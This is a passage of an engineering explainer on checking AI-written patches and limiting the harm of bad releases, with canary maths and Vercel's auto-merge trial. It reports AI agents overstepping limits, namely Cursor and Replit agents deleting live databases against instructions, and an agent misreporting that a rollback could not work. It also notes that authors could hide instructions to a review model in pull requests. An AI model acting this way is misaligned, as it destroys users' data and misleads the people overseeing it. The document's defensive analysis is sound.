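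Replay takes some preparation. Both versions need to start from the same stored data, or a request to cancel an order may fail because the order isn't there. The environment needs stand-ins for outside services, so that replaying a purchase doesn't charge a customer again. The comparison should ignore details that differ on every run, such as the time of day. The team also has to protect any personal data in the recordings.

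Recordings can also miss rare events. If a situation arises once in 100,000 requests, a replay of 12,000 has an 11% chance of including it. A team can improve on a random sample by adding requests from month-ends, unusual customers and past incidents. Even then, replaying ordinary requests can't show whether a security patch works.

### Attacking the patched program

For security patches, the easiest improvement is to test with more than one proof-of-concept input. A fuzzer can produce variants of the original input, and a team can collect others from separate bug reports. Shen and colleagues found that their three best agents stopped the original crash on more than 97% of tasks. The rates fell to between 75% and 82% when the patches also had to withstand variants of the input, and to roughly half when they also had to preserve normal behaviour. Extra crashing inputs can't check whether a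 patch preserves normal behaviour.

Checks are stronger when the agent doesn't see some of the test inputs until it has finished. Several systems in the AI Cyber Challenge wrote each patch using one or a few inputs, then tested it against a wider set before submitting it. In the final, the organisers went further and tested each patch against the inputs from all the teams.

Fuzzing after the patch searches for unknown crashes, including ones the patch introduced. It needs a small program that feeds inputs to the code, and usually a sanitizer, a tool that stops execution when it detects an error such as an out-of-bounds memory write. The choice of sanitizer matters because the most common memory sanitizer doesn't detect arithmetic overflows, and one vulnerability in the competition was an overflow of this kind.

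A short fuzzing run that finds nothing is weak evidence that a patch works. If a fuzzer needs an hour on average to find a particular crash, five minutes gives it about an 8% chance. Starting from the original crashing input and trying similar ones can improve those odds. Two of the seven finalists fuzzed their patches briefly. Shellphish, which fuzzed for five minutes, was the team whose submitted patches were all correct. The other was the team with only 23.3% correct. Two teams are too few to show how much the fuzzing helped.

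Longer fuzzing also has limits. Zhang and colleagues ran fuzzers on the competition's 63 vulnerabilities three times, each for up to six hours on 16 processor cores. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The Java programs often required inputs with a complicated structure, which random changes tend to break. In one PDF library, the fuzzer kept hitting the same easily triggered delay and never reached deeper faults.

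Looking only for crashes also works much better in some languages than in others. Opad, a tool originally for C programs, rejects a patch if it causes a crash or a memory error. Wu and colleagues report that it rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches in its own evaluation. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) adapted it to Java and tried it on 110 wrong patches. The Java version caught none with up to 20 generated tests per patch, and three with up to 50. Java prevents most memory errors, so a wrong patch is more likely to give a wrong answer than to crash.

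### Good patches that strict checks reject

Every added check can reject correct patches. If five checks each independently reject 3% of correct patches, together they reject 14%. A check usually rejects a correct patch because it accepts only one way of solving the problem.

The SWE-ABS researchers inspected their new tests and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests tied to the developers' patch. In one case, the program had to report an error when a table's columns were in the wrong order, and the generated test passed only if the error message matched the developers' wording exactly. The repaired test checked only for the important parts, such as the names of the expected and actual columns.

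The 10.6% that Yu and colleagues call a false-negative rate is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of good patches rejected. After the researchers repaired the tests, these 53 tasks accounted for 501 of the 2,184 rejected patches, or 23%. If some of the repaired tests are still too strict, the study overstates how many patches were wrong. Even without these tasks, 1,683 patches were rejected, about 15% of all the patches that had previously passed.

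PATCH-SIM, proposed in the 2017 Java study, needs no reference patch. It records the statements each test executes, in order, before and after the patch. A good patch should barely change how the passing tests run, and should change how the failing tests run more. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if it changes the run of any passing test too much, or at least as much as it changes the runs of the failing tests on average. It usually took five to ten minutes per patch.

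In the main experiment, PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones. But with only 29 correct patches tested, the true rate at which it rejects correct patches could still be as high as about 10%. On 194 patches written by human developers, it rejected 16, or 8.2%. Six of these substantially changed how passing tests behaved. The other ten barely changed behaviour but used different statements to produce it, for instance by calling another function that did the same job.

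A stricter threshold rejects more wrong patches but also more correct ones. At its strictest setting, PATCH-SIM rejected 71 wrong patches instead of 62, along with 4 of the 29 correct ones. Wu and colleagues report that on a later, larger collection from a different repair tool, PATCH-SIM rejected 210 of 493 wrong patches and 3 of 10 correct ones. A team's rejection rates will therefore depend on the kind of patches its agent writes.

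The value of such a check also depends on what the team does with the patches it rejects. Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 patches are correct, and a check performs as PATCH-SIM did, rejecting 56% of wrong patches and 8% of correct ones. It rejects about 11 wrong patches and 7 correct ones, and the share of accepted patches that are wrong falls from 20% to 11%. If a person reads the 18 rejects, the 7 correct patches are delayed, which may be acceptable unless one of them is an urgent security repair. If the pipeline discards the rejects and tells the agent to try again, the agent may replace a correct patch with a wrong one that passes the check.

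Filtering out bad patches can do more harm than good if the filter also discards correct ones. In one evaluation that Wu and colleagues describe, researchers counted how often the first patch offered by each of ten repair tools was correct. The total was 176 without filtering. Filtering with PATCH-SIM reduced it to 127, while a newer filter, PRISM, raised it to 185.

A team can measure false rejection by running its checks on old changes that have worked well in service, provided it first updates any test that recorded the old behaviour. It should include several different correct patches for the same fault, because testing only the developers' patch would not reveal a check that rejects every other correct one. If the checks reject none of 300 good patches, the false rejection rate is probably below 1%. People should examine every rejection, since some of the "good" patches will be wrong,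 as ten of the 16 flagged Java patches were.

### Which check to use for which fault

No check in this table replaces the others, and the last two faults need somebody to go back to the requirement.

| Fault | Check most likely to find it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline skipped tests or misread their results | Known-bad patches and a list of expected tests | A record of each test's result |
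| The program sometimes fails on the same input | Repeated runs of the old and new versions | Enough runs to see a rare failure |
| A limit or condition is slightly wrong | Mutation testing of the changed lines, then a test for each real gap | The correct answer at the limit |
| The program breaks a general rule on unusual inputs | Property-based testing | A rule strong enough to exclude wrong answers |
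| The patch changes behaviour it should have left alone | Differential testing against the old version | Someone to judge which differences are intended |
| The patch disrupts everyday use in a way nobody tested | Replay of recorded traffic | Representative recordings and matching stored data |
| The patch blocks one attack but not similar ones | Several proof-of-concept inputs | Inputs that the agent hasn't seen |
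| The patch causes a new crash or memory error | Fuzzing after the patch | A suitable sanitizer and enough time |
| Nobody wrote the code for a required feature | Tests written from the requirements | A complete list of requirements |
| The agent misunderstood what the program should do | Review by someone who knows its purpose | A reader who hasn't first read the agent's explanation |

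## How to limit the damage of a wrong change after release

A patch can pass every check described so far and still have a fault that nobody thought to look for. Limits on damage help even then. If a new version serves 1% of users for its first hour, a fault in it will usually affect about 1% of users in that hour, whether or not anyone anticipated it.

Limiting the damage of a wrong change is the main argument for releasing some changes without approval when tests alone can't justify it. The expected loss depends on how many changes are wrong and how many people each one reaches. Suppose 2% of an agent's patches are wrong. Better tests might halve that share, while releasing to 1% of users first could cut the number of people each wrong patch reaches by 99%. But a limited first release only helps if a monitor or a person detects the fault before the release widens.

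Engineers use "blast radius" to mean the number of users, systems or records that a wrong change can affect. The share of users isn't always a good guide to the blast radius, because a program serving ten people may still have permission to delete everyone's records.

### What the agent can touch

An agent's credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, determine what it can do. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying things out. When it hit a problem with its credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the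 token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. One request removed the live data and its backups in nine seconds. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars.

The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advisory, and that the systems an agent calls have to enforce the limits. He also complains that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but admits that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. A token restricted to the staging environment should have made the request fail,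 regardless of why the agent sent it.

Replit, whose agent builds and runs software for people who may not be programmers, had a similar failure in July 2025. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies while Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying it out (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters, according to his own site, SaaStr. The agent could still reach the data because the app's development and live versions shared one database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit now gives each app separate development and live databases, and for most apps the agent can read live data only through a read-only copy.

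The cause of a third deletion is in dispute. In December 2025 an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, the tool Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it deleted and recreated an environment, interrupting the service for 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, and nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and argued that the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It called the interruption brief, without giving its length, and said it affected one service in one region and prompted no customer inquiries. The newspaper also reported a second AWS outage, but a spokesperson told GeekWire that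 it had happened in another part of Amazon.

In both accounts, an engineer had more access than expected. Narrower permissions would probably have prevented the deletion, whether we call it an AI failure or a user error. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems.

A repair agent needs to read the code, write to its own copy and run tests in an isolated environment. It doesn't need access to the live database, the release rules, the monitoring thresholds or its own permission settings. Short-lived credentials also help, because the agent can't reuse an expired token. But a released patch runs with the program's permissions, not the agent's. An agent with no access to payroll records could write a patch that deletes them when the payroll program runs it, so the program should also have only the access it needs.

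### Backups the agent cannot alter

A backup is useful only if whatever destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. According to Crane, Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data, so one request removed both. PocketOS at first had to restore a three-month-old copy, which was missing newer customers whom the payment company was still billing. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

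A team can avoid this problem by keeping copies in a separate account whose credentials the agent has never held. Delaying deletion also helps. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to both.

Restoring even a well-protected backup loses any data recorded after it was made, which could be a full day's orders if the company backs up nightly. Slow corruption is harder to recover from. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and takes 40 days to notice that a patch is damaging records, every backup it still has contains some of the damage.

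Engineers should also practise restoring data, and shouldn't rely on the agent to know whether they can. After the Replit deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't work, but it did, according to Lemkin's post, which LatestLY reproduces.

### Releasing to a few users first

Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of requests. If a canary release sends that version only 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. An engineer watching the total might miss such a small rise, so the monitor has to report each version's errors separately. It should also compare the versions over the same period, because usage may differ between a Sunday and a Monday.

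In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen expect that as AI writes more of their code, companies will want canaries as a lighter safeguard. At CloudKitchens, more than 80% of service releases already use a canary.

CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024, which didn't involve an AI agent, shows what can happen without this step. The company's security software runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates to the patterns it uses to recognise attacks. One such update crippled millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

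CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definition file, which listed 21 values to compare with an update's patterns, and the software, which supplied only 20. The tests and earlier updates had used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st value, so the software never needed to read it. The update of 19 July had a specific pattern there, so the software read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. An automatic validator had approved the update because it was also written for 21 values.

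Higher test coverage might not have helped, since the tests had probably run the same comparison code on the other 20 values. A test with a real pattern in the 21st field would have exposed the fault. A staged release would have limited the damage even if nobody had suspected a mismatch, because crashing computers are easy to notice. CrowdStrike had treated these updates as configuration, meant for responding quickly to new attacks. It now releases them to larger and larger groups, waiting after each one.

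Releasing in stages delays a security repair for everyone outside the first group. paddo reports that Vercel moves through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users at six hours a stage, so the last users wait a day. Amazon takes most of a week. For an urgent repair, a team can shorten the stages without skipping them. Even a ten-minute first stage would probably have exposed the fault in CrowdStrike's update.

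### How long a canary has to run

A canary quickly exposes a version that fails a fifth of its requests. For a smaller fault, it needs enough requests to distinguish a real rise in errors from chance. If the old version's error rate is *p*₁ and the new version's is *p*₂, each version has to handle approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

requests. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good versions have a 5% chance of appearing different. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

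For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the part in square brackets is 0.002995 and the divisor is 0.000001, which gives about 23,500 requests per version. A canary that receives ten requests a second reaches that number in 39 minutes.

| Old error rate | New error rate | Requests per version | Time at ten requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,060 | Under 2 minutes |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,900 | 5 minutes |
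| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 39 minutes |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 | 6.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.65 million | 46 hours |

Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* recommends using the canary stage to catch severe problems, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and leaving subtler comparisons to later, larger stages.

The times in the table depend on how much traffic the canary receives. If the whole service receives ten requests a second and the canary gets 5% of them, detecting a doubling of the error rate takes 13 hours. Google advises running only one canary at a time so that their effects don't mix. If each canary takes 39 minutes, this allows at most 36 releases a day, which a busy agent could easily exceed. Releasing changes in batches avoids this limit, but then if a canary fails, it's unclear which change was at fault.

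Adding more measurements brings more false alarms. With twelve independent measurements, each tested at the 5% level, a harmless release has a 46% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Google suggests using perhaps a dozen at most, starting with those that reflect what users experience, such as failed requests and slow responses. Checking the results every minute and stopping at the first significant difference also raises the false alarm rate, unless the team uses a test designed for repeated checks.

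A canary helps most when rolling back takes longer than noticing the fault. Suppose a service handles 200 requests a second and needs ten minutes to roll back. If a new version fails every request, 120,000 requests fail during the rollback after a full release, but 6,000 fail if a canary receives 5% of traffic. If the new version instead raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, it has to handle about 23,500 requests before anyone can be confident of the rise. About 24 extra requests fail by then, with or without the canary. The canary then reduces the extra failures during the rollback from about 120 to about 6.

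### Faults that a canary misses

According to *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, the navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users notice. That is useful, but three-quarters of incidents would remain.

Some faults are too rare for a canary to catch reliably. If a patch fails on one request in 100,000, a canary that handles 23,500 requests has a 21% chance of encountering the failure. Even then, a single extra error would be hard to spot among the about 24 that the old version would normally produce.

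Other faults take too long to appear. A program that slowly uses up memory may run well for two days, and a fault in the month-end accounts may not show until the month ends. paddo describes how Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to three changes, after internal tests lasting several weeks had found no problem. Microsoft's Azure cloud had an outage of eight and a half hours in October 2025 when valid customer settings triggered a dormant bug, even though it had staged releases and a saved copy of a good configuration.

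A silent fault produces wrong answers without raising an error. If a patch makes the library's program stop charging late fees, every request still succeeds and the error rate doesn't change. Monitoring the average fee per late return would expose the problem, but somebody has to choose that measurement beforehand. A patch that opens a new security hole may not change any measurement until an attacker finds it.

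A fault can also affect only one group of users. Suppose 1% of users have a particular phone, and a patch raises their error rate from 0.1% to 10%. The overall error rate only doubles. Reporting errors by type of phone would make the fault obvious much sooner. A canary that runs only in a region where nobody uses that phone can't reveal the fault, however long it runs.

The canary can harm users who are still on the old version if both versions share a database, because the new version may write damaged records that the old one then reads. Errors could then rise in both versions, so comparing them would show little difference. For this reason, Google recommends also checking the service against fixed targets.

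### Switching off and rolling back

A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. A team can install a patch with its flag off, turn the flag on for a few users, and turn it off again within seconds if the patch causes problems. As paddo points out, the flag has to be in the program before an outage, because adding one requires another release. Flags also make testing harder, since ten independent flags have 1,024 combinations. Changing a flag also changes the live system. In Google's experience, new program versions and configuration changes trigger most incidents, so an agent shouldn't be able to turn a flag on for everyone at once.

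A monitor can trigger a rollback automatically when the canary's errors exceed a limit. This matters most when an agent releases a patch at night, when engineers may not be watching. According to paddo, Stripe, a payments company, released changes to its payment systems 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them, or 18%. Stripe hasn't disclosed how many of those rollbacks were false alarms.

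Rolling back a security patch restores the vulnerability. If the vulnerable feature isn't essential, switching it off may be safer than going back to the old code.

Retries weaken a canary just as they weaken tests. At 80% power, a canary misses one in five patches that double the error rate. If its misses are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five such patches gets through. Sending the task to a person after one or two rollbacks reduces this risk.

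### What a rollback cannot undo

Rolling back to the old version fully reverses a change to a button's colour, but it doesn't reverse what the new version has already done to data or to the outside world.

- Deleted or corrupted data stays that way. If a patch overcharges 400 library members, rolling it back stops new mistakes but leaves 400 wrong balances. Recording which version wrote each record makes the damaged ones easier to find.
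- Changes to a database's structure can stop the old version from working. If a patch removes a column, the old program may fail when it looks for it. A safer approach is to add the new column first, keep both in use for a while and remove the old one in a later release.
- Leaked secrets stay leaked. A team can replace a password that a patch has written to a public log, but it can't replace a customer's medical history.
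- Messages and payments have already gone. The team can send a correction or a refund, and it should have a procedure for doing so before the release.
- Software on other people's devices may be out of reach. Phone apps have no rollback, and CrowdStrike needed ten days to get about 99% of its Windows sensors back online.

A separate system that the patch can't change can limit some of these harms. It might block refunds beyond 100 an hour, or keep deleted records for a week. Where no such limit is possible, the case for human approval before release is much stronger, because even a canary release could do permanent harm.

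### The dispute over Amazon's retail outages

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. One of them left shoppers unable to check out or see prices for about six hours.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes an internal note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, the note also required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denies introducing this rule. Amazon says that only one incident involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that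 the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Business Insider described a different rule, according to NDTV. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical systems would need two people to review each change. This may be compatible with Amazon's denial, since the rule is about critical systems rather than AI tools. NDTV also reports that 6.3 million orders were lost in the outage on 5 March and that, according to internal documents, the cause was a change somebody had released without formal approval.

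The two sides agree more about how the harm spread. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, an extract from the Business Insider report, mentions updates that spread widely because the systems that distributed them lacked safeguards. Amazon concedes that its systems allowed an engineering team's error "to have broader impact than it should have".

### What might have prevented each incident

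The entries for Amazon's retail outages are the least certain because the public accounts contain few technical details.

| Incident | More test coverage | Human approval | Narrower permissions | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Probably not, though a better test would have | Unlikely | No | Would have limited it |
| Replit, July 2025 | No | Only if the system had enforced it | Yes | No |
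| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | No | Probably, from a second engineer | Probably | No, it was already confined to one region |
| Amazon retail, the incident involving AI advice | Unclear | Perhaps, from someone who knew the wiki was outdated | Unclear | Would probably have limited it |
| Amazon retail, 5 March 2026 | Unclear | Perhaps, if nobody could bypass it | Yes, if the release system had refused unapproved changes | Would probably have limited it |
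| PocketOS, April 2026 | No | Only if Railway's system had enforced it | Yes | No |

More test coverage would not have prevented the three deletions. The agents acted directly on live systems, so there was no patch for the tests to reject. Lemkin's agent had a rule requiring human approval, but this was only an instruction that the agent could ignore.

These incidents became news because they were sudden and easy to describe. An AI patch that miscalculates a few invoices a week is less likely to make the news, even if it eventually costs more. The table therefore probably overstates how often narrower permissions would help and understates the need to monitor for silent faults.

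A team can check whether its safeguards work before depending on them. It can release a deliberately faulty version to a small canary group of test accounts and time the rollback, restore last night's backup to a spare machine, and try to delete a test database using agent credentials that shouldn't have access to it.

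## How to relax human approval one class of change at a time

Safeguards that limit the harm from a wrong patch affect whether it is worth having a person approve the patch first. The answer will rarely be the same for every change, so a team can stop requiring approval for one class of change, observe the results, and then consider the next.

### When waiting for a person pays

Waiting for approval has a cost every time, but it only helps when the reviewer stops a wrong patch. Let *q* be the chance that a patch is wrong despite passing its checks, *r* the share of wrong patches that review stops, and *L* the average loss if a wrong patch ships. Waiting pays when

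*q* × *r* × *L* > cost of delay + cost of review.

Some made-up numbers show how the rule works. Suppose 5% of an agent's patches are wrong, review stops 30% of those, and waiting costs $600 per patch, including the reviewer's time. If a wrong patch costs $20,000, review saves an average of 0.05 × 0.3 × $20,000 = $300 per patch, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the patch should ship without review. At $2 million, review saves $30,000 and the patch should wait. The savings equal the cost of waiting when a wrong patch costs $40,000.

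Few teams know *L* precisely, and rare disasters can dominate it. Suppose most wrong patches cost $20,000, but one in 100 costs $2 million. The average loss is then $39,800, just below break-even. If one in 50 costs $2 million, the average loss is $59,600, review saves $894, and the patch should wait for review. With 5% of patches wrong, a disaster happens once in 2,000 patches in the first case and once in 1,000 in the second, and most teams don't have enough records to tell which rate applies to them.

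Real losses can vary even more. Amazon had an outage that lost 120,000 orders and, three days later, one that lost 6.3 million, according to NDTV. A team that can't rule out a loss as large as the second can require approval, or it can reduce the worst case, for example with a canary release, before relaxing approval.

Waiting for approval can also be expensive. If attackers are exploiting a fault and each day of exposure costs $40,000, waiting a day costs more than the $30,000 that review saves in the second example, but waiting an hour costs about $1,700. The team should therefore find a reviewer quickly, and skip review only if nobody is available.

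W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who worked on quality control, proposed a similar rule for factories in 1986, which Baudin (2017) explains in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and otherwise inspect none. With a $600 inspection and a $20,000 loss, the threshold is 3%, so a 5% error rate would justify inspecting everything. This is the opposite of the earlier answer because Baudin assumes that inspection finds every defect. If it finds only 30% of them, the threshold rises to 10%, and a 5% error rate no longer justifies inspection.

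### Sorting changes into risk classes

Changes in the same risk class should have similar chances of being wrong and similar consequences if they are. The length of a change is a poor guide to either. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, describes a test of the company's reviewing agent on old pull requests. The agent objected to a one-line text change. Engineers assumed the agent was mistaken, but the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

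Companies also disagree about which classes are safe. Vercel treats changes to tests as low-risk. Meta's RADAR, which merges some changes without a human reviewer, excludes AI tasks with "test" in their names so that agents don't alter the testing system unsupervised. Adding a test is less risky, but Meta's caution seems right for changes that edit or delete existing tests, because a weaker test can let through many later faulty patches.

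Permission can also depend on what produces a change. At Meta, once engineers approve a program that makes fixed, mechanical edits, its changes need no individual AI review. Agents follow reusable sets of instructions for tasks such as removing unused code, and each set must qualify for permission separately. According to Adams and colleagues, a set needs 60 days with no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes. The minimum matters because 60 days without incidents are weak evidence if an agent merged only five changes. Daily caps of 10 to 2,000 changes limit the damage if a set with a good record starts to fail.

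A classifier's most expensive mistake is labelling a dangerous change low-risk. Suppose it labels 1,000 changes low-risk, and review saves $30 on average for each one that really is low-risk and $30,000 for each dangerous one. If ten of the 1,000 are dangerous, reviewing them all saves about $330 per change, which is less than the $600 cost of waiting for review. If 20 are dangerous, it saves about $630 per change, so the whole class should wait for review. A team should therefore test its classifier on many changes it knows are dangerous, including those that caused past incidents.

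Holding back more changes catches more of the dangerous ones, but not all. Abreu (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment*, reports results for an early Meta model used to choose which changes to hold back during sensitive periods. Holding back the 10% of changes rated riskiest caught 27.9% of serious incidents, and raising that to 50% caught 84.6%. About 15% of serious incidents still came from the half rated safer.

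### The steps towards automatic merging

1. Define the risk classes, and write fixed rules for changes that always need a person, whatever the classifier decides.
2. Run the classifier silently while people continue to approve everything. Have engineers label a sample of changes without seeing its answers, because a "low risk" label could influence them.
3. Show the labels and the reasons for them to authors and reviewers, and give them an easy way to report mistakes.
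4. Allow automatic merging for the lowest class only. Authors should still be able to ask for a review.
5. Have engineers thoroughly examine a random sample of the changes that merged automatically.
6. Restore approval if results cross a threshold set in advance, or if the model, the tests or the code changes substantially.

The fourth step is for the pipeline to test each change together with the others about to merge, because two changes that work separately can fail together. *State of Merge Queues* (Danjou, 2026) reports that such failures affected 0.77% of merges in teams of two to five developers and 12.5% in teams of more than 40. Danjou's company, Mergify, sells software that catches these failures before they reach the main code. Automatic merging could make such failures more common by increasing the number of changes in progress.

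The audit in the fifth step can't protect users from most wrong patches, because if engineers examine 10% of changes, they will miss about 90% of the wrong ones. Baudin describes a similar case in manufacturing, where a factory receives 1,000 very reliable parts a day. Inspecting 260 of them only increases the average time between deliveries with an undetected defect from 249 days to 332.

An audit is meant to measure the error rate and detect any rise in it. It can also find faults that nobody has reported and dangerous changes that the classifier labelled low-risk. If 230 changes merge automatically each week, auditing 10% of them covers about 300 changes in 13 weeks. If none of those 300 is wrong, the error rate is probably below 1%.

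### Vercel's trial

In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) describe how Vercel took most of these steps. The repository holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards. Engineers open more than 400 pull requests there each week, and every one used to need a person's approval. On average, a pull request took 29 hours to merge once it was ready for review.

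Reviewers gave more than half of their approvals without comment and approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes. Phamous and colleagues conclude that mandatory review was "already theater". But the repository's usual revert rate was only 1.7%, so even a careful reviewer would have approved most changes without finding anything wrong.

Vercel's classifier uses Gemini, Google's language model, to read each pull request's title, description and changed lines. It labels changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure high-risk. It labels changes to styling, documentation, tests and switched-off features low-risk, along with refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The model has to quote lines from the change before giving a label, so that it relies on the code and not the title. Regardless of the model's label, a pull request that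 changes 100 or more files counts as high-risk, and changes to certain protected parts of the code need a human reviewer.

The classifier labelled 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes high-risk, and the fixed rules may have caught some of the rest. Vercel tuned the model to err toward false alarms, but it also defaults to "low" when it finds no evidence of risk. This default is a weakness when the danger is something missing, such as a permission check, because there is no line to quote as evidence.

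A pull request's author could also hide instructions to the model in the code. Vercel removes invisible characters and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors. Phamous and colleagues say that, at worst, a successful attack would get one low-risk change approved. But an attacker would try to get a dangerous change labelled low-risk, so the damage could be much greater.

The trial had three phases:

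- In the first phase, the classifier labelled every pull request, but its labels had no effect on merging. The team spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions.
- In the second, Vercel's agent posted each label and the reasons for it, and engineers could report mistakes.
- In the third, the agent approved low-risk changes automatically. High-risk changes got a warning and still needed a person's approval.

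Before starting, Vercel decided to stop if the revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times the usual rate), if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, or if engineers turned against the system. Setting limits in advance was sensible, but the revert limit was loose. If 58% of changes merged without review and the rest got no worse, the revert rate for unreviewed changes would have to rise from 0.4% to about 6% before the overall rate reached 5.1%. Vercel also compared the final results for unreviewed changes with a stricter limit of 1%.

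In the third phase, 671 low-risk changes merged without review, and engineers reverted none of them. Another 513 low-risk changes received a voluntary review, and engineers reverted two. The median time to merge was 0.5 hours without review and 2.3 hours with it.

Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. For large high-risk changes, the average wait for a first review fell from 24.7 to 9.0 hours. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers may have read more carefully, but the new warnings could also have prompted them to look for security problems.

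One rollback during the trial followed an incident caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled the change high-risk, and a person had approved it. Human approval can therefore fail even when the reviewer has a warning, though a single case can't show how often that happens.

### Whether skipping review made a difference

The trial was too small to measure whether skipping review made a difference, though Phamous and colleagues write that it "made no measurable difference". None of the 671 unreviewed changes was reverted, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.6% on the revert rate. This is good evidence that reverts are rare in this class. But the bound is higher than the 0.39% rate among reviewed changes, so review could have been preventing some reverts.

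The two reverts don't show that unreviewed changes were safer either. If review made no difference, the chance that both would fall in the reviewed group is (513/1,184) × (512/1,183), or about 19%.

The formula for canary releases also gives the number of changes needed for a fair comparison at a 5% significance level and 80% power. The last column assumes that all 400 of a repository's weekly changes can be included in the trial, half with review and half without.

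| Rise in the rate of reverts or incidents | Changes needed in each group | Time at 400 changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% to 1.2% | 1,900 | 10 weeks |
| 0.4% to 0.8% | 5,800 | 29 weeks |
| 0.4% to 0.6% | 19,500 | Nearly 2 years |
| 0.02% to 0.04% | 117,600 | More than 11 years |

Detecting a doubling from 0.4% would have taken about ten times as many changes as Vercel had. The last row could represent serious incidents. These may account for most of the expected loss, but most companies will never have enough changes to compare serious-incident rates directly.

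The trial also has problems that more data would not solve. Vercel didn't assign changes to review at random. Authors were probably more likely to ask for a review when they felt unsure about a change, which would make the reviewed group riskier from the start. A count of reverts also leaves out silent faults and faults that engineers fix with another patch, and both may go unnoticed for longer in code that nobody has read. Vercel has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells AI tools for developers and used its own in the trial.

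Even so, Vercel's decision may be right for most of the class. If 0.6% of changes are wrong, review stops 30% of those, and each one that gets through costs $20,000, then review saves an average of $36 per change. If the true error rate is ten times higher because most faults never lead to a revert, review still saves only $360. For styling and documentation, the loss is usually far below $20,000. The larger risk is a security change with the wrong label.

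As with RADAR, a stronger trial would have required review for a random half of the low-risk changes. A team that wants to keep most of the speed could choose a random 10%, though the trial would take longer. The team can also measure *r* directly by planting faults in pull requests and removing them before merging. Planting 80 faults takes much less time than running a trial with nearly 12,000 changes. If reviewers catch 24 of the 80, *r* for that kind of fault is probably between 20% and 40%.

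Results from other companies have similar limits. Intercom approves about 19% of its pull requests automatically. In its pilot of just over 100 automatically approved changes, engineers reverted none, which only shows that the revert rate was probably below 3%. The company also reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. These figures compare changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them, and the agents may have had easier tasks.

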